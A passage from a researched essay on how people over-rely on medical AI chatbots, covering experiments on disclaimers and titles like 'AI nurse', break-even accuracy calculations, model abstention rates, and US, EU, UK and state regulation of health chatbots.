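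The reflective chatbot wasn't clearly better for those who stayed, either. In one scenario, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport and gets stuck behind a truck. Without a chatbot, this bad luck raised the share of people who would take the less reliable route next time by 32 percentage points. With the chatbot that gave direct answers, it raised the share by only 10 points, a significantly smaller increase than with the reflective one. But in a scenario about magazine subscriptions, the direct chatbot's advice was muddled and made people more susceptible to a marketing trick.

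BIT did not measure how often people followed wrong advice. Someone who abandons an online survey also loses very little, whereas a patient who abandons the AI nurse at midnight may have only his own first guess to rely on. Before adding a compulsory step, a hospital should find out how many patients would quit because of it and what they would do instead.

### Publishing how good the system is

A hospital could publish how often its AI nurse is wrong instead of warning that it can be. The earlier game-show experiment suggested that an accuracy figure makes people rely less on a poor AI. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people can also choose between systems. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a mark on the skin was cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision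 themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the bad systems had a misleadingly high one. A group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data. With both scores, they could identify the good system with certainty.

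Accuracy scores did not change how many decisions people handed over, but they helped people avoid bad systems. Participants earned a fixed amount for each correct decision, and their earnings imply that the scores led to about 1.2 more correct decisions in ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw both scores got about three more decisions in ten right than people who saw neither. Yet they handed over only 57.7 percent of their decisions, even though the good system was right nine times in ten and Erlei and colleagues expected people to get only about 55 percent right on their own.

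That last result casts doubt on the idea that accurate information will lead people to rely on AI just as much as they should, and on the fear that a high published figure will make them leave every decision to it. Both points rest on the decisions of 30 people about loans, reviews and pictures of other people's skin.

Disclosure helped these participants choose a system, which is a different skill from spotting a wrong answer. They never saw an AI's answer before deciding whether to accept it. A patient portal has one AI nurse, so the nurse's accuracy figure could help a patient decide whether to use it or phone a doctor, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. The misleading scores also resemble the earlier example, in which a truthful overall figure hides missed heart attacks.

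### Fewer disclaimers in the answers

Many chatbots no longer include a medical disclaimer in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked a range of language models 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines, repeating each question three times. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

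They found such a disclaimer in 26.3 percent of answers from the one 2022 model they tested, 12.4 percent from 2023 models, 7.5 percent from 2024 models and 0.97 percent from 2025 models. Two of the 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, never included one. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1 percent of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8 percent of answers about emergencies, when a patient has the least time to find out that the answer is wrong.

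These tests date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The researchers also accessed the models through the interface for software developers, so they did not see notices that companies add to their own websites, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. The 11 percent rate in the later study of mental health answers suggests that results depend a good deal on the subject and the choice of models.

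When the researchers tested models on medical images, the more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous and want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. The experiments support adapting disclaimers more than they support putting one on every answer. If a general notice barely changes what people do, removing it does patients little harm. But the reminder that worked on the LSAT questions was part of each answer, so developers may be removing disclaimers from where they are most likely to work.

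### Disclaimers in court

A disclaimer can help a company in court even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Walters v. OpenAI began after ChatGPT summarised a lawsuit for a journalist and falsely accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the summary and never published it, but Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors.

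Air Canada did worse in Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 case before a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about claiming a reduced fare after a death in the family. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

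Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. The example is imperfect because the airline relied on a correct page elsewhere, not on a warning that the chatbot could be wrong. The two decisions are easy to reconcile. Walters complained about what a stranger might have believed, but the only person who read the statement didn't believe it. Moffatt lost money by acting on an answer from the company whose fares he was asking about. An AI nurse's patient would be in Moffatt's position. However, neither a Georgia trial court nor a Canadian small-claims tribunal binds other courts, and neither case involved an injury.

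Judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents that cited cases invented by AI. Blanchard and colleagues cite a December 2025 decision by a federal court in Oregon as an example of treating this as the lawyer's failure to verify. By mid-May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving material invented by AI, though this doesn't give an error rate because the number of filings that involved AI is unknown. Some lawyers failed to check even though they are trained to look up cases and can lose their reputations if they don't, so it is hard to expect more checking from a patient who has seen a one-line disclaimer in small print.

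How much weight a court should give a disclaimer therefore depends on what the court is deciding. When it is deciding how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, as in Walters, a visible warning is relevant whatever its average effect. That effect matters much more to whether a hospital took reasonable care to prevent injuries. Judging by the evidence from medical students and the third tissue experiment, a general warning may prevent very few injuries. A disclaimer protected the bank in Hedley Byrne, but its reader was a business that could have asked for better security, a protection the man with chest pain doesn't have.

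A hospital that wants credit for its warning could test it before launch. It could give volunteers descriptions of symptoms and a mix of right and wrong answers from the AI nurse, show the warning to half the volunteers, and count how many in each group would stay at home when they should call an ambulance. A judge could then consider the results along with the wording of the warning.

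## How accurate a system must be before extra reliance helps

A hospital that ran such a test might find that patients follow its AI nurse more than they would follow a plain chatbot, however the warning is worded. This extra reliance could still help them. Patients who follow more of the nurse's wrong answers will probably follow more of its right ones too, so they benefit overall if the nurse is accurate enough. How accurate it must be depends on how well patients would judge for themselves, and on how much the harm of causing a mistake outweighs the benefit of correcting one.

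### The break-even accuracy

Suppose 1,000 patients each ask the AI nurse a question and it answers 900 correctly. On their own, 60 percent of the patients would have been right. Because the AI is called a nurse, 100 more patients follow its answers, 90 of which are right and 10 wrong. Of the 90 patients who follow right answers, 54 would have been right anyway and 36 avoid a mistake. Of the 10 who follow wrong answers, four would have been wrong anyway and six make a new mistake. The title therefore prevents six times as many mistakes as it causes.

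To make this general, let a be the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Let u₁ be the users' unaided accuracy on those questions, and u₀ their unaided accuracy on the questions the system gets wrong. The title raises the uptake rate by d₁ for right answers and by d₀ for wrong ones. B is the gain from a corrected mistake and C the loss from a new one. The title does more good than harm when

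a(1 − u₁)d₁B > (1 − a)u₀d₀C

The left side is the product of the share of right answers, the chance that the user would otherwise have been wrong, the extra uptake and the gain. The right side is the equivalent product for wrong answers and users who would otherwise have been right. This assumes that every answer is simply right or wrong, and that the people the title persuades are as able as everyone else.

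The formula gets simpler if people are equally accurate on both kinds of question (u₁ = u₀ = u) and the title raises uptake of right and wrong answers equally (d₁ = d₀). The two d's then cancel, so a more persuasive title does more good or more harm, but can't turn one into the other. Solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

a = uC / ((1 − u)B + uC)

| Users right on their own | Loss from a new mistake | Break-even accuracy |
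|---|---|---|
| 60% | Equal to the gain from a corrected one | 60% |
| 60% | Five times the gain | about 88% |
| 80% | Five times the gain | about 95% |

If the gain and the loss are equal, the system only has to be more accurate than its users. People who are good at a task need a much more accurate system, because they have less to gain from its right answers and more to lose from its wrong ones. For example, the same AI nurse could be worth promoting to patients but not to the hospital's own staff.

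Choosing a value for C is harder than it looks in the table. For a man having a heart attack, the gain and the loss are about equal, because sending him to hospital when he would have stayed at home does as much good as keeping him at home when he would have gone does harm. By that reasoning, anyone who would recognise fewer than 98 percent of heart attacks should put more trust in an AI nurse that recognises 98 percent. C becomes much larger than B when most of the right answers concern small matters and the wrong ones concern serious ones. An AI nurse that was excellent on cholesterol and poor on chest pain could be 97 percent accurate overall and still do more harm than good. The hospital should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of question.

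### Keeping the harm constant

Some supporters of a stricter limit reject this weighing, because a patient who dies after following bad advice does not benefit from the good advice that other patients followed. They think the limit should keep the expected harm from wrong answers at the level it would be without the title.

That harm is the error rate, multiplied by the uptake rate for wrong answers, by u₀ and by C. The title changes only the uptake rate, so the permitted error rate has to fall in proportion:

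new limit = old limit × old uptake / new uptake

If the title raises the share of wrong answers that people follow from 40 to 60 percent, the limit on errors has to fall from 3 to 2 percent to keep the harm the same. In 10,000 answers, people would then follow 60 percent of 200 errors instead of 40 percent of 300, which is 120 wrong answers in both cases.

Uptake can't rise above 100 percent, which restricts how far this rule can tighten the limit. If people already follow 80 percent of a plain chatbot's wrong answers, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, even a title that persuaded everyone would lower the limit by only a fifth, from 3 to 2.4 percent.

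The two calculations can give different answers. Suppose 10,000 patients use an AI system with a 3 percent error rate, 80 percent of them would be right without it, and a new mistake does five times as much harm as a correction does good. Calling the system a nurse raises the share of its answers that patients follow by 20 percentage points, for right and wrong answers alike. Patients then follow 1,940 more right answers, which correct 388 mistakes. They also follow 60 more wrong answers, which cause 48 new mistakes and do as much harm as 240 corrections do good. The title therefore helps on balance. But if patients already followed 40 percent of wrong answers without the title, the constant-harm rule would still require the hospital to cut the system's error rate by a third.

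If the hospital can afford to respond by reducing its errors, patients keep the 388 corrections and avoid the extra harm. But if it would drop the title or withdraw the nurse instead, patients end up worse off overall.

### Accuracy in the hands of patients

Both calculations need an accuracy figure, but a model's score when tested by itself can be misleading, as Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) show in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults worked through one or two scenarios each. Some had help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web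 searches and their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average and chose the best course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the best course of action in less than 44.2 percent. People without the models chose the best course of action about as often as those using them, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

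Some of the loss in accuracy came from users leaving out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. In conversation, the models named a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of cases. Naming a condition is not the same as giving good advice, but if the break-even accuracy is 88 percent, a model can look comfortably accurate enough in the laboratory and still fall well short with patients.

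Across all groups, people chose the correct course of action 43 percent of the time. By the formula, if every mistake mattered equally, the models alone were accurate enough to justify more reliance than people placed on them. If a new mistake did five times as much harm as correcting one did good, the break-even accuracy would be 79 percent. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, reached only 64.7 percent.

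Far more capable models have since replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether patients would do better with them. A newer model might ask about symptoms that people leave out, which would solve part of the problem, but the usual tests wouldn't show whether this had helped patients. In some scenarios, a model scored above 80 percent on matching exam questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent. When the researchers used a language model to play the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted how real people did.

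Connecting a model to a hospital's records may also make it less accurate in some cases. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that presented 20 models with false medical claims. The models failed to reject about 9 percent of the claims when they were written casually, as in a Reddit post, and 46 percent when the same claims were written in formal clinical language, as in a discharge note. An AI nurse with access to patient files reads far more clinical language than a plain chatbot does, so an error in a patient's file could lead it to give that patient wrong advice.

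### When the simple version fails

The simple formula assumes that a title raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount, which is a reasonable starting point for patients. Marvin Kopka, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, told Live Science that people without expertise have "no way to judge" whether a chatbot's output is correct. Bean and colleagues' results fit this. They found that 34.0 percent of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 38.7 percent of those users put on their final lists. People did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

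But the assumption does not hold when people already accept nearly all of the right answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a title that made everyone follow every answer they consulted would have raised the share of right answers followed by about 7 points and the share of wrong answers followed by about 20. If users are right 60 percent of the time on their own and a loss is five times as large as a gain, the break-even accuracy would then rise from 88 to about 95 percent.

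People's unaided accuracy can also differ between the questions a system gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If misleading symptoms fool both the patient and the AI nurse, the nurse's errors do less damage, because the patient would have been wrong anyway. If patients on their own would correctly answer 60 percent of the questions the nurse gets right but only 30 percent of those it gets wrong, the break-even accuracy falls from 88 percent to 79 percent. If the nurse instead fails on easy questions, which 90 percent of patients would get right, the break-even accuracy rises to 92 percent.

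There is a little evidence that chatbots do fail on easy questions. Two of Bean and colleagues' participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Difficulty can't explain that error, since the case was the same. This is only one pair of conversations, though, and the researchers call it extreme.

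### Declining to answer

A hospital can also meet a stricter limit without a more capable model if its current model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. A patient who gets no answer relies on his own judgment, so the break-even formula applies to each question separately. If patients are right 60 percent of the time and a new mistake does five times as much harm as correcting one does good, the AI nurse should answer only when it has at least an 88 percent chance of being right.

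Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge in fields that include health and law. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Newer models don't necessarily guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although only one other model beat it on factual knowledge.

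A rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out everything the model got right. Combining the rates with the models' other scores gives approximate results for all questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
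| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

The last column leaves out partial answers. Claude got the most questions right, but its full answers were the least likely to be correct. At a break-even accuracy of 88 percent, extra reliance on either Gemini model would help and extra reliance on Claude would hurt. At 95 percent, only Argon would meet the threshold, and only barely. The questions were hard and general, so the figures don't predict how well any of the models would answer questions about chest pain. They do show that a system can achieve a low error rate by abstaining, but Argon left half of the questions without a full answer.

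Developers seem able to reduce guessing without teaching a model much more. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92 percent to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

A test's penalty for wrong answers affects whether abstaining looks worthwhile. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on the same earlier version, Argon answered 50 percent of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63 percent, but Astra guessed far more often. Because the test subtracts one point for each wrong answer, Argon scored 42 and Astra 43. If each wrong answer cost five points, Argon would score about 10 and Astra about minus 30. A developer seeking a high score under the existing penalty would have no reason to prefer Argon, even though it is safer for patients.

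A limit also has to specify what counts as an error. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent and about three hours later as 2 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model was 51 percent. A 3 percent limit would mean very little unless the regulator also specified the test questions and whether the rate was a share of all questions or only of those the system answered in full. Argon's wrong answers, for instance, were 2 percent of all the questions but 4 percent of the full answers it gave. If the limit applied to all questions, a hospital could meet it with an AI nurse that refused to answer almost all of them.

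Declining to answer can also harm patients. If a man with chest pain was already going to stay home, he will still stay home after the AI nurse declines to answer, so the nurse should decline by sending him to someone who can examine him. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, and the experiment found no significant evidence that using a model made them more cautious.

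### More reliance on better systems

Agarwal and colleagues used a similar rule in their fact-checking experiment. They measured how often people classified a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be true. If the AI would do better alone than those people, it should decide. With GPT-4o, the best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the statements it was uncertain about. Showing people the AI's estimates for those statements added almost nothing.

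They then estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still assigned people some of the statements, but a much smaller share, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. Better systems can therefore justify more reliance, which counts against treating high uptake as harmful in itself. A title that led people to overrate GPT-4o might lead them to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol about as much as they should.

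Agarwal and colleagues combined the newer model's estimates with the way people had responded to GPT-4o's, rather than running a new experiment with participants. They also gave every mistake equal weight. The statements they used came from a database and were complete, whereas a patient may forget to mention that the pain has spread to his arm.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers don't agree on how to measure the quantities in these formulas. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and describe the field as fragmented. They excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, because someone who agrees with a system may already have held the same opinion.

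One approach is to count how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject. That is enough for the constant-harm rule, which needs only the uptake of wrong answers with and without the title. For the break-even formula, researchers also have to know who switched from a wrong answer to a right one and who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Twenty of the 22 studies used a procedure with several steps, which lets researchers track these switches if people answer alone before they see the advice. But answering first can change how people treat the advice, as it did in the face-matching experiments, and few patients write down a diagnosis before they consult a chatbot.

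Agarwal and colleagues avoid that problem by recording only whether the final decision was correct at each level of AI confidence. This works when the AI reports a reliable probability, but a chatbot usually replies with a paragraph. Bean and colleagues compared people who had a chatbot with people who didn't. This comparison reflects everything that goes wrong, including symptoms that users never mention, but finding the causes required a separate reading of the conversations.

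To test the effect of a title, a hospital could extend that design to three groups: volunteers with no AI, volunteers with the plain chatbot, and volunteers with the same chatbot under the name "AI nurse". The first group would show unaided accuracy, and the difference between the other two would give d₁ and d₀. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed concerned education, business or leisure, so they would be a poor substitute for testing patients on their own kind of problem. The review also gives a hospital little reason to assume that a redesign would fix whatever it found, because attempts to improve appropriate reliance succeeded in seven studies, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six.

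## Rules that set duties by what a maker claims

A hospital that finds its AI nurse is not accurate enough has no duty to act on the finding unless a law creates one. Several laws already set duties according to how a maker presents its product. Some limit only what the maker may claim, while others use the claim to decide how safe the product must be. Makers have found ways around most of these laws. Such rules can cover the AI nurse fairly easily, but a plain chatbot is harder to cover because its maker claims very little for it.

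### Medical devices and their stated purpose

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, though Congress has exempted some kinds. A device maker normally must register the product, meet manufacturing standards and report injuries. For many devices, it must also give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of performance before selling them. The maker's intended purpose therefore determines whether the rules apply, but much of what they require concerns how well the product works.

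A 2016 exemption covers certain software that advises health professionals. The FDA explains the exemption's four conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and it must let her review the basis for each recommendation so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

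The fourth condition is about reliance, so this is one of the few official documents to build automation bias into a legal test. The FDA describes the same errors of commission and omission that psychologists do, and adds that the bias gets worse in an emergency, when there is no time to consider anything else. Software meant for urgent decisions therefore can't meet the condition. For example, the agency won't enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

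To satisfy the condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and what is missing or unexpected in a particular patient's record. The January revision also relaxed an older rule, so software may now give a single recommendation instead of a list of options if only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate.

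The evidence for the test is weaker than it should be. Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the agency supports its point about automation bias with one journal article from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. Plenty of newer evidence supports automation bias, but the claim about time pressure has less support. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced how many right answers people followed but barely changed how many wrong answers they followed.

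The condition also requires only that a professional be able to review a recommendation. The Greek teachers had a checklist beside every exercise and still left much of the error uncorrected. The FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, which could reveal this problem, but it doesn't ask them to count how many wrong recommendations doctors accept.

The exemption doesn't cover the AI nurse, because it applies only to software that advises professionals. The FDA states in the same guidance that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Read literally, that statement covers the hospital's chatbot whatever it is called, and perhaps the plain chatbot too.

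In practice, the FDA has not regulated most of these products. Under separate policies, it does not enforce the rules against some low-risk software for patients, and Covington notes that the January guidance contained nothing new about health chatbots or symptom checkers. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, by September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices that contained some AI, but none that used generative AI, which writes its own text. Commercial chatbots were outside its oversight. Hospitals have therefore been able to offer patients generative chatbots without the FDA deciding how often the chatbots may be wrong.

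#### Wellness wording

Another exemption covers products for general wellness, such as fitness trackers. The wording of a maker's claim can decide whether a product qualifies, even when the code could be the same. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) excludes an app whose maker says it helps treat an anxiety disorder, but exempts one whose maker says it tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". The agency adds that an exempt product has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

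However, a product can lose the exemption through its interface or functions as well as its advertising, for instance if it gives guidance on treatment, prompts a specific clinical action or claims clinical accuracy. A chatbot that tells a man his tight chest is a strained muscle and that he should rest is giving treatment guidance, so calling it a "wellness companion" shouldn't preserve the exemption.

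The policy could do harm by limiting what a wellness product may say about an out-of-range reading. The product may tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. A company that wants to keep its wristband exempt therefore has a reason to send a mild suggestion about an alarming pulse when the wearer needs to be told to call an ambulance.

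The January revision expanded the exempt category. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), written by the law firm Polsinelli, explains that the FDA used to regard any blood pressure estimate as inherently medical but now accepts that some wearables can report one as wellness information. Companies were already using the category for AI. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that turns users' readings into wellness recommendations, and told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no submission to the FDA. In the same article, lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

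#### "Not intended for diagnosis"

ChatGPT Health is the most important example of a product whose maker claims little for it. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 to help people understand test results, prepare for appointments and look into health questions, using medical records they upload, but says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic's rival product carries a similar statement, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

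Lawyers disagree about whether such a sentence works. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two Harvard students, argues it doesn't. The FDA can infer what a maker intends from any relevant source, including the product's design, its distribution and what the maker knows about its actual use. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. The students argue that if it sells a health version without guardrails against self-diagnosis, diagnosis is one of the intended uses.

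Mintz (2023), a law firm's note that predates all of these products, takes the opposite view. It interprets the FDA's rule to mean that the agency couldn't regulate a chatbot just because the company knew people used it for medical purposes. The company would have to promote or encourage that use.

The exception behind Mintz's argument looks narrower than the note suggests. The regulation protects makers of devices already lawfully on sale when health care providers use those devices in unapproved ways. A man at home asking a chatbot about his chest is not a provider using an approved device. Even on Mintz's reading, a company that names its product "Health" and invites people to upload their records has arguably encouraged medical use. The students seem to have the stronger argument about ChatGPT Health. The question is much closer for plain ChatGPT, because the case against OpenAI would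 rest mostly on what the company knows.

So a modest label works partly because the FDA hasn't tried to look beyond it. The agency could do so without a new statute, but it would then be responsible for a product that hundreds of millions of people use for everything from recipes to tax returns.

#### Testing the finished product

The FDA is considering a different approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it published in August 2026 with comments due by 19 October. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency would judge risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and one for how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

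Neither scale refers to claims of expertise, so the AI nurse and the plain chatbot would get the same rating for the same reply about chest pain. A reply that told the man what to do would count as riskier than one that only gave him information.

The paper also suggests competence tests loosely modelled on the way clinicians qualify. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the detail that the FDA would test the finished product users see, not the underlying model by itself. That matters because in Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using a model did far worse than the model did alone. If the tests involved real patients, the results would reflect any effect of the name "nurse", and a separate rule about names would be unnecessary. The FDA hasn't committed to such tests.

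It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That may be sensible for software that drafts radiology reports, because a radiologist sees the mistakes. It is less reassuring for software that advises patients at home. A patient who stays home and dies may never appear in the chatbot's safety data unless someone links the conversation to the death certificate.

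This is far from being law. The FDA says the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, counts more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Covington notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later. The new paper also leaves open which chatbots are devices.

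### Europe

European Union law comes closer to the proposal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the maker presented it, as well as its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for.

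Under that test, the same wrong answer could be a defect in the AI nurse but not in the plain chatbot, because the public can reasonably expect more from something a hospital calls a nurse. The test therefore sets a stricter standard for products presented as authorities, though it gives no numerical threshold. Foreseeable use also counts, so the plain chatbot's maker can't rely on having made modest claims about it.

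Two more provisions would matter to the man with chest pain. A company that presents itself as a product's maker by putting its own name or trademark on it is liable as the manufacturer, so a hospital that put its logo on another firm's chatbot could be liable even if it wrote none of the code. Companies can't exclude or cap this liability by contract, so the cap in OpenAI's terms would not apply to such a claim. According to the directive's preamble, a warning alone can't make a defective product safe.

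A chatbot maker's best defense is that bad advice isn't a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a health column in the Austrian newspaper *Krone* that recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the physical object she had bought.

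That ruling interpreted the old directive, and the new one's preamble still says that information is not a product. But a chatbot differs from a newspaper because it is software whose function is to produce answers. An answer that endangers someone therefore looks like a malfunction, much as a wrong dose from a computerised insulin pump would. A court could disagree, and this may be the directive's most important open question for general chatbots.

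An injured person also has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, although a court may presume some of these when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The man would have to show that he would have gone to hospital if the reply had been right. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost money through a chatbot's bad legal advice would need another claim, such as negligent misrepresentation.

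Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices.

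Article 14 would do little for the man at home, because it supports the work of a trained overseer and he has none. Evidence about general warnings also suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy. Article 15 may help him more, because it requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires the provider to declare that level in the instructions.

The Act also relies on a system's intended purpose, as stated in the maker's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells a general model can exclude emergency triage in its terms. If a hospital then deploys the model as a triage nurse, the hospital takes over the duties of a provider. This fits the argument that whoever chooses the label should bear the responsibility, but nobody has those duties when patients use the general chatbot for triage on their own.

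### Reserved words

Some laws reserve particular words for products or people that meet a standard. The most developed example for machines is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which lets the government list terms that businesses may use only for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself, whatever words it uses. A company that avoided "self-driving" but chose a name like "Autopilot" could still commit this second offence.

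The Act is unusual because a vehicle has to pass a safety test before a company can use the word to sell it. To be authorised, the vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government has to write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The driver is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company can avoid the test by selling its system as driver assistance, but then it has to tell buyers to keep watching the road. The full scheme is not yet running, and the government has been planning to start it in the second half of 2027.

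A health version might reserve the titles "nurse" and "doctor" for AI systems that advise at least as safely as a careful and competent nurse or doctor. That would address the worry about punishing honest hospitals, since a hospital whose system met the standard could use the title. It would also give Wong's suggestion about "intelligent assistants" a definite procedure, because someone would test the system before patients use it.

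California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from using terms that imply they hold a health professional's licence or that a licensed human is giving the advice, however accurate the systems are. The boards that license health professionals can act against developers and deployers who break the law. A hospital might argue that the name "AI nurse" implies neither, because patients would understand from "AI" that no human is answering. If that argument failed, the hospital could simply rename the product.

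Several states have gone further for mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. In Illinois, a company may neither advertise therapy by AI nor provide it unless a licensed professional conducts it, so the law covers the service as well as how it is advertised. But the law exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and don't purport to be therapy, so a company could avoid the ban by selling its chatbot as self-help, even if the chatbot discusses someone's panic attacks every night.

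### Enforcement so far

Most of the cases that regulators have brought concern claims, and the clearest doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's answers were right. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to customisable characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks a court to stop the unlawful practice of medicine. State law forbids anyone to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to, without a licence. The board doesn't have to show that any individual was harmed, so it avoids the hardest part of a claim under the EU directive.

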